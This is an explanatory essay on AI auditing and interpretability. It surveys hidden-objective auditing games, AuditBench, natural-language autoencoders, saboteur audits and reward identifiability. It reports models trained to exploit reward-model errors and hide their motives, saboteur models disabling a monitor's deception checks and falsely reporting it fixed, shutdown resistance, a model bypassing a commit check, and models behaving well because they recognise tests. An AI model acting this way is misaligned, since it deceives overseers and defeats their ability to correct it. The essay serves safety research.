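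She might object that the worst explanation is far-fetched. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that researchers could express such judgements as probabilities and update them on the evidence. But if two explanations predicted every test result equally well, the tests don't change the odds between them. If she thought beforehand that a harmless explanation was a hundred times likelier than a sinister one, she should still think so afterwards. That may be reasonable, but the reassurance comes from her initial judgement, not from the tests.

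She also has to decide how closely an explanation must match the model to survive, since no simple explanation of a large model answers every question perfectly. A strict limit may leave only explanations that happen to agree, while a looser one keeps more rivals, which makes agreement harder to reach but more informative when it occurs.

Explanations can also agree on a test that is too coarse to answer the safety question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits using a test that could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. That is precise enough to support the claim that the circuits do much the same job. But if the auditor is worried about a failure that happens once in a thousand uses, two circuits could pass as interchangeable and still differ on the cases that concern her.

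### Auditors rarely know all the rivals

The analyst in the regression can describe every pair of weights that fits, because the two weights in each pair add up to 2. Nobody can describe every explanation that fits a language model. Even if all the known explanations give the same answer to a safety question, one that nobody has found might give a different answer.

An auditor's candidate explanations can all agree on a safety question and still be wrong. Suppose the network with two pathways has a third neuron, C, that also copies the input and turns the output on, and the auditor doesn't know about it. When she runs her circuits with everything else set to 0, {A}, {B} and {A, B} pass as before. All three predict that disabling A and B will stop the leak, but it continues because C is still on.

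Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, name two assumptions that would rule this out: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, and that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. They write that "validation is not identification" and argue that researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make a causal claim and test at least one of them, as economists are expected to do.

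Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section setting out these assumptions. Eight of the ten relied at least partly on success on a measure such as faithfulness in place of the missing argument. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the figures don't show how common the practice is.

More searching may not complete the list. The twenty searches in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found circuits that together used 7,382 different connections. The total grew with the number of circuits, which suggests that further searches would have found more. The searches also rewarded circuits for using different connections, not for predicting different behaviour, so they could have found many more circuits and still missed one that gave a different answer to the safety question.

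Which circuits pass also depends on how researchers run the test. One method keeps only the circuit's own connections. A more lenient method keeps every outgoing connection from any component where at least one of the circuit's connections begins, so a circuit can pass because of connections that aren't part of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the lenient method raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

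Removing a circuit may also be a weak test. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing a different task's circuit did. The circuits shared most of their components, whether or not the tasks were related. If an auditor removes a circuit and the bad behaviour stops, she has learned that the model needs those components, but many other circuits might have passed the same test. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within a task.

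An auditor can make progress by searching only for rival explanations that pass the tests and imply that the model is dangerous, rather than listing every rival. If she finds none, that is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

### Deployment differs from testing

The surviving explanations were kept because of test results, but the safety question is usually about deployment. An auditor can work out what each explanation predicts for any new input she can describe, even one she can't test, and check whether the predictions agree. She can't do this for inputs she fails to anticipate. On unfamiliar inputs, the model may also use a mechanism that none of her explanations describes, in which case they can all agree on a wrong prediction.

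Some evidence suggests that this happens even with modest changes to a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task that differed in features such as sentence structure, or whether the prompt used names or single letters. The researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In some of the other pairs, neither circuit did, which the researchers consider their strongest evidence that the model used different mechanisms. These pairs included variants of the name task in all three models studied.

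This seems to conflict with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where circuits transferred broadly. But that paper changed only how common the words were, while this one changed the form of the task. Both results could hold if models treat rare and common words alike but handle different kinds of sentence differently. An auditor would then need to know how inputs will change in deployment before relying on her explanations there.

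*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the best-known circuit for the name task fails systematically on some harmless inputs. An auditor who based a safety conclusion on that circuit would not have seen these failures in its average score.

The behaviours that matter for safety are also longer than the ones researchers usually explain. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced a single token (a word or part of a word). Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult to explain. A coding assistant might write thousands of tokens before it reaches the point where it would either mention a security flaw or hide it. Several explanations could give the same prediction for its next token but different predictions about whether it will mention the flaw.

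### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell when it is being tested, it may behave well for that reason, and this difference between testing and deployment is especially hard to fix. An auditor can vary the harmful requests as much as she likes, but if the model recognises every test, she never sees how it behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested. Every result she can get from behaviour alone fits two explanations, that the model always refuses harmful requests and that it refuses them only during tests. These explanations predict different behaviour in deployment.

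The conclusion that the model is safe is not secure by the standard of agreement, and more tests of the same kind won't change that. The auditor can fill most other gaps in her evidence by adding the missing cases, but here the model may recognise the new cases as tests too. She could try to make them more realistic, but she would still need a way to tell whether the model recognised them as tests.

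An auditor can try to avoid this problem by intervening inside the model to change x₂. Anthropic's researchers did something like this in the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed earlier. But interpreting such an experiment requires an explanation of what the intervention changed, and that explanation can also have rivals, as that case showed.

Redundancy could make the intervention falsely reassuring. Suppose now that A and B are separate detectors, each of which responds to signs of a test, and that the model behaves well if either is on. The auditor finds A and disables it. The model still behaves well, so she concludes that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests, but B is still detecting them. Disabling both detectors would have revealed the problem, but she would have had to find B first.

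## What audits for hidden objectives have relied on

Researchers have practised auditing on models deliberately given a problem, so that they could check the auditors' answers. These exercises can show what evidence led to a right answer and whether anyone needed to know the network's algorithm to reach it.

### A model trained to please its grader

The best-known exercise is the blind game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that scores responses by imitating human judgement. A reward model can make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about them could get high scores without giving good answers.

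Anthropic's researchers made up 52 mistakes in how reward models score responses. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described the mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes that it had only read about. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that the model had learned to expect high scores for them, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general.

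At this stage the model readily said so when asked. The researchers therefore also trained it never to admit the reasons for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know how it was trained. Three of the teams also received a representative sample of the training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviours that had the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

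### A feature and a document

The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then get the full list of mistakes by reading those documents or by asking the model what it knew about the subject.

The best-performing team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder. One researcher gave the model several sentences, including one about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", then browsed the autoencoder's features that became active and the training text that activated each one most strongly. One feature responded to text about errors in reward models. The search took 90 minutes.

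The interpretability evidence was a feature that fired, which the team used mainly to find a document. Nobody traced how the model turned a request for a recipe into a recipe with chocolate. Doing so would probably not have changed the team's answer, because if two different circuits could each have explained the chocolate, the document would have been compatible with both.

Other tactics needed no access to the model's internals. Auditors chatted with the model and listed its odd responses. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a supposedly private note and let the model continue it. The model sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

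Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance because there were only four teams. It also points out that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real model's problem.

### Extracted knowledge or a text search

The researchers first thought the feature had revealed knowledge the model was withholding. They later realized that it might only have matched similar texts, since the auditor's sentence and the crucial documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

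As part of a wider study of eight auditing techniques, they tested this by using the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and doesn't involve the audited model. The search found the documents equally well, so the winning team could have reached the answer without looking inside the model.

In another case, features provided evidence that a search of the training data did not. Searching the data with the model's chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But while the model writes that recipe, features about reward-model errors are active alongside features about cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model error features on and off and found that they partly caused the model to include chocolate.

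This is the strongest internal evidence in the exercise, because an intervention connects a suspicious concept to a particular behaviour. It still doesn't identify the algorithm, because several accounts of how those features led to the chocolate could fit the result.

The features also depended on the autoencoder's training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes follow-up work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues. Their automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about reward models. An auditor of a real model may not know which documents to include. Anthropic concluded that its work did not yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

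### The same objective in an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They used Anthropic's documents but a simpler training method, which taught the model to prefer whichever of two responses exploited more of the mistakes. They then had Claude interrogate the model, and trained the model to prefer answers that gave nothing away. Its confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew the objective.

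Two techniques from the original study revealed almost nothing in the replica. One makes the model write the user's next message, in case it has learned to keep secrets only when it speaks as the assistant. The other asks it to continue a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. In Anthropic's model, they had revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

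The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama, with none of the planted documents in its training data. They ranked features by how active they were at the start of the model's replies and examined the top 20. One of these features was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward models. The researchers suggest that the model has learned a common mechanism for all these behaviours.

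That claim is about mechanism, but the evidence for it is that one feature is active where the claim predicts. The feature might drive the behaviours, or it might only become active after something else has produced them. In ordinary Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for could easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team.

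### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Testing tools on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

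An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. Black-box tools change only how the investigator prompts the model or samples its responses, while white-box tools read or change the model's internal values. At the end, the investigator made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

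| What the investigator had | Kind of tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | – | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |
| Chat and many prefilled openings for the model's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages that the model wrote as the user | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat and many passages of raw text for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |

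In the three best conditions, an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often didn't use them, or used them badly.

The five white-box tools helped only on the easiest models, as their average effect relative to ordinary chat shows.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | How the researchers trained it not to confess | Change in success rate |
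|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating discreet answers | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitating discreet answers | Close to zero |
| Documents | Learning from discreet answers and from confessions to avoid | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Learning from discreet answers and from confessions to avoid | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. Some models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when they discussed specific laws. With ordinary chat, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to question the model about policy until the bias appeared in its answers. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

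No white-box tool helped with the models that flattered Anthropic's staff. The investigator found the flattery by having the models write the user's side of the conversation. The models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to test how the models treated people from different companies.

The investigator also sometimes failed to use accurate white-box evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. Its features pointed to the formats used in competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty hindered the audits, because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

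AuditBench counts a run as a success if one of the investigator's ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. The score therefore measures whether the truth is on a short list, which is useful if someone can check all ten guesses afterwards. Because the investigator does not have to rule anything out, a high score would be little evidence that the investigator could tell the right hypothesis from its rivals.

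The models may also be easier to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a network, whereas a problem that arises in ordinary training could be spread more widely.

### Turning activations into sentences

An investigator has to interpret features, usually by reading the text that activates them. Some newer methods give their results as sentences instead. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether they represent the situation as a test. In AuditBench, an oracle helped the investigator find a model's bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

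A natural language autoencoder works without questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of internal values h and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the values, producing h′. Training rewards the pair for making h′ close to h, and the researchers measure success by

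fraction explained = 1 − (average squared distance from h to h′) / (average squared distance from h to the mean of all h)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions could score well without being true or even readable, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French before passing them on, and the score fell only slightly. The information therefore seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

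However, the verbaliser's output includes some fabricated claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it wrongly described the passage as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several nearby positions in the text were more likely to be true. Removing true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether any individual claim was true.

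Anyone can check these claims by reading the passage. There was no such record of what the model was "thinking", which is what an auditor cares about, and the heuristics may not work for claims about that.

Activation oracles have a further weakness. Unlike verbalisers, they are asked questions, and a question can suggest its own answer. When the researchers trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

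One experiment gives some reason to trust the verbaliser's descriptions. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the verbaliser's description to say that even numbers would be penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into internal values, and added the difference to the model's own internal values. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change. This suggests that the description had captured something the model was using, although the original behaviour was brittle and apparently does not occur through Anthropic's public interface.

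Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method reads what a model's internal values encode at one point and cannot currently reveal the algorithms the model implements. So even an accurate description from this method would not be an explanation in the sense of a claim about which algorithm the model runs and where.

### Finding the first objective without the training data

The same researchers used their method on a version of the model from Anthropic's original game. They gave automated auditors various combinations of tools and counted an audit as successful if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. This time, both the language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder had been trained only on generic text.

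Auditors using the language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of this as an instance of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder did not help because it had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

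The verbaliser may have succeeded by reading the idea of reward-model errors in the values the model produced while writing the recipe. Alternatively, it may have recognised the odd recipe and filled in the rest from its own weights, which contained what the planted documents had taught because the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could infer more than the values encode, and they interpret this result as a sign that their training drew out the model's latent knowledge.

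Either account is enough for an auditor looking for the root cause, because either way she learned something true about what the model had been taught. To claim that the model was thinking about reward models as it wrote the recipe, she would have to rule out the second account.

The choice of layer also mattered. When an autoencoder was trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions of its features often covered individual habits but did not mention reward models. Another auditor could have picked that layer, read sensible descriptions and missed the objective.

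### What Anthropic uses before a release

Anthropic has also used these methods in pre-release audits of models with no planted problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had decided, on little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. As in the original game, a description of the internals led to a document that provided most of the evidence.

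In another case, the auditors had two explanations of a model's behavior with different implications for safety. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. It might have been trusting its own arithmetic, or it might have been planning to deceive the user about the tool's result.

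Some of the verbaliser's descriptions referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to hide it. They also used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. The graphs indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's.

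In this case, the auditors identified part of a mechanism. It explains why the model wrote 491, but it explains less about why the model didn't mention 492, the omission that made the case look deceptive. The main evidence about the omission is the timing of the references to deception, which comes from a method that sometimes produces false information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of the model's internal values indicated that it recognised the test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten it never said so. The descriptions indicated the same in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from thinking it was being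 tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

An auditor can therefore use it to compare tests, which partly addresses the problem of models that behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. But she can't use it to certify that a model has not recognised a test. On a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's own words did.

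The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a document that reports how the model was tested, says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It adds that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The behaviour was already visible, but the internal evidence affects how to interpret it. Knowingly breaking a rule is a more serious concern than doing so unknowingly, which may call for better instructions.

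This evidence is part of what Anthropic calls its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present across most situations without the company knowing. The assessment supports one of them. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adverse training, and the training that the current models received.

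In its next system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the estimate at "low".

Mythos 5.2 has a still newer card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. If so, it's hard to say how much any single piece of evidence, internal or behavioural, affects the decision.

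### Testing the audit on saboteurs

Anthropic has tested whether a lighter version of its pre-release audit would catch a model working against the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade audits. They mixed these with two benign models and asked Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, to identify the saboteurs.

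An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Bowman had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company.

His evidence came from transcripts. In one, someone asked a model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model disabled the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed. In another, the model's written reasoning referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. This behavior was damning however the network had produced it, so nobody needed to identify a feature or a circuit.

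Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only one saboteur. The agent's notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left out the sabotage by the other two models, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. Bowman found those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

He also missed some evidence. When the researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues expect audits to have much more trouble with sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, and with models that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over.

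### Finding a problem and ruling one out

The auditors in these exercises did not need a unique explanation because they could check their leads in other ways. A suspicious feature led them to a document or a line of questioning, and what they found did not depend on whether they had interpreted the feature correctly. A false lead wasted time but did no other harm as long as they kept looking. For finding problems, the evidence favours the pragmatists, and much of it favours methods that don't involve looking inside the model.

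The exercises also gave the auditors advantages that they wouldn't normally have. Most of the problems had been planted, and the teams in Anthropic's game knew that something was wrong with the model and received an example of its behaviour. A grader who knew the right answer then decided whether they had succeeded. If an auditor of a real model settles on the wrong root cause, nobody has the right answer to correct her with, and she may stop looking. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't establish that the objective she has named is the only one that fits.

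It's harder to show that a model has no hidden objective, because no single document or transcript can settle the matter, though one can be enough to expose a saboteur. Most of these exercises did not test this, since every model in them had something to find. The saboteur audit included two benign models, and Bowman classified both correctly, but he would only say that the chance of sabotage was below 50%. Both had misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, and one had made a false report while acting as a monitor. In a real audit, he would have followed up these warning signs. But to rule out sabotage, he would also have needed some reason to think that his search hadn't missed something important, as it had with the saboteur whose plan emerged from half a sentence.

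## Whether a hidden objective can itself be uniquely identified

A hidden objective named in an audit is a proposed explanation of the model's behaviour, and other objectives may explain the same behaviour. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the model in which they had planted an objective was pursuing high scores in general, but someone who saw only its behaviour could have described a collection of unrelated habits instead. Researchers knew about this problem of identifying goals long before anyone audited a language model.

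### Many goals for one pattern of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent might take. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward on average. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and found that there are many. One of them gives zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing a reward function that favours the observed policy over the alternatives as strongly as possible, but this breaks the tie without showing which reward function the agent actually has.

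Suppose the coding assistant reports security flaws in files that a human will review and stays silent about flaws in other files. If it always takes the action with the higher reward, reporting must be worth more than silence in reviewed files and less than silence in the others. Any rewards that meet those two conditions fit its behavior. Silence in an unreviewed file could be worth 1 more than reporting or 100 more, and the assistant would act the same way with these files, although only in the second case would it give up a lot of other reward to stay silent.

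This assumes that the assistant pursues its objective competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, including any errors and biases. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

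The five planner-reward pairs below fit the coding assistant equally well. The last column shows what would happen if a later version had the same goal but always chose the best action for achieving it.

| Goal | How the assistant acts on it | With better planning |
|---|---|---|
| Report flaws in reviewed files, hide the rest | Always picks the best action | No change |
| Report all flaws | Overlooks flaws in unreviewed files | Reports all flaws |
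| Hide all flaws | Blunders by reporting flaws in reviewed files | Hides all flaws |
| None | Follows a fixed habit | No prediction |
| Hide flaws in reviewed files, report the rest | Always picks the worst action | Does the reverse of what it does now |

The last two rows look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest pair. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward generates the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a programmer can build the pairs in the first, fourth and fifth rows from a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, which makes them nearly as simple as any pair can be. A few more lines will also reverse both the reward and the planner in any pair, as with the second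 and third rows, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which any chosen pair is the shortest.

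Their subject was human preferences, but the theorem about planners applies to any agent. People who find it obvious that the assistant isn't always choosing the worst action are relying on assumptions about which goals are likely and what competent behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone can't supply them. An auditor can still check some of her assumptions about competence. If the assistant finds the flaws in unreviewed files when asked to look for them, it is harder to believe that it can't see them.

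### When an ambiguous goal does no harm

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider ambiguity about a goal harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result when used. This applies the earlier standard of agreement among rivals to goals. For several kinds of data, they worked out which changes to a reward function would go undetected even with unlimited data.

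One such change, potential shaping, gives the agent credit for reaching a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. If R is the original reward for moving from state s to state s′, the new reward is

new reward = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the credit attached to each state and γ is a number below 1 by which the agent discounts each later step. Suppose a model can write tests before it finishes a program. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the state of having written tests and 0 elsewhere. The change adds 9 to the step of writing tests and subtracts 10 from the next step. The discount reduces that 10 to 9 when seen from the start, so the two cancel. The model now seems to value tests for their own sake, but its best course of action is the same as before. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment, so this ambiguity is harmless for forecasting what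 a competent agent will do.

The second, more dangerous kind of change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a human reviews half of an assistant's work, and the assistant can either fix a bug carefully, for a reward of 1.5, or take a shortcut. Under goal A, the shortcut's reward is 1 whether or not anyone reviews it. Under goal B, its reward is 2 if nobody reviews it and 0 if somebody does.

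| Goal | Careful fix | Shortcut, with half the work reviewed | Shortcut, with a tenth reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 |

In testing, where half the work is reviewed, both goals lead to careful fixes every time. If only a tenth of the work is reviewed in deployment, an assistant with goal B will start taking shortcuts.

The shortcut's average value in deployment could be any number. If an unreviewed shortcut is worth u, a reviewed one must be worth 2 − u to keep the average at 1 during testing. The average in deployment is then 0.9u + 0.1(2 − u) = 0.2 + 0.8u, and u can be any number. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, the reward functions that fitted the old environment can give that action any average value in the new one. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as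 well as the action, which seems right for an objective that involves not getting caught.

Different kinds of data leave different ambiguities.

| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly rational agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of an agent that makes costly errors less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes |
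| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Some potential shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of a course of action | Only rewards for impossible steps |

An agent that makes errors reveals more about its objective than a perfect one, because the frequency of its errors indicates how much better one action is than another under that objective. Asking the agent to compare outcomes reveals even more. For example, an auditor could distinguish goal A from goal B by asking the model whether a shortcut is better when a human reviews it or when nobody does. But a model with a hidden objective can't be relied on to answer honestly, so the auditor often has to use its choices, which are less informative.

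These results assume unlimited data, generated in the way the analyst supposes, and Skalse and colleagues accept that neither assumption holds in practice. Within those limits, the most useful remedy is to observe the agent in more than one environment. For example, testing the assistant with a tenth of its work reviewed would distinguish goal A from goal B. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that for agents whose choices include a particular kind of randomness, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. However, more environments don't necessarily resolve the ambiguity between goals and planning errors, and they don't help if the model recognises every one as a test.

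### Scheming or confused

Auditors usually want to know something narrower than a model's whole reward function. The Google DeepMind team's companion piece describes a model that introduces a security vulnerability into critical monitoring code. The team wants to know whether the model was scheming or only confused. Scheming would be a reason to sound the alarm, while confusion would call for more ordinary fixes.

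Both hypotheses fit the act, so a description that only predicts more vulnerabilities of the same kind can't distinguish between them. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a case where their predictions differ. If the developer adds a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them, that should be enough to stop a confused model, but a model that intends to subvert its monitoring will find a way around it.

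To choose between the hypotheses, the investigator needs evidence about situations like this one, not just a forecast of the original act. But she doesn't need a unique explanation. A model could be confused in many ways and through many circuits, and she doesn't have to determine which if she can rule out scheming. The Google DeepMind team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

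Two hypotheses may not be enough, however. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines misalignment as knowingly violating the user's intent, and a mistake as causing harm without realising it. It lists ten cases where concerning behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation, and some of those explanations would be hard to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when testers inserted fake defamatory content about Anthropic into the real ones. It had taken the content for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model), which it had been trained to ignore. Some Gemini models recognised that they were being tested for a particular bad action and took it on purpose. An investigator who ruled out ordinary confusion in that case and inferred scheming would have been wrong.

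The Google DeepMind team attributed Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance in the shutdown experiment described earlier to conflicting instructions. That explanation also looks less settled in light of a larger study. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which clearer instructions also made a difference. But the models were less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to do so was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If the models were only unsure which instruction had priority, one might expect the opposite.

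### Investigating two models' motives

*Model Incrimination* sets out a method for investigations of this kind and applies it in six environments where models do something concerning. The researchers read a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the environment to test each hypothesis's predictions.

In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to add an automatic check to a software library and commit a small file. The check found many existing errors and blocked the commit. The model was supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

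The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. To test for a misunderstanding, they asked the model about the situation in the third person. If it mistakenly thought that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes have said so, but it never did.

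Next they tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, reasoning that a model with something to hide would choose a narrow review. It chose a narrow review no more often after taking the workaround than after fixing the errors. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they warned that they could easily be wrong. The model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. It might also have knowingly broken the rules but been unwilling to cover it up, which is a worrying explanation that this test did not rule out.

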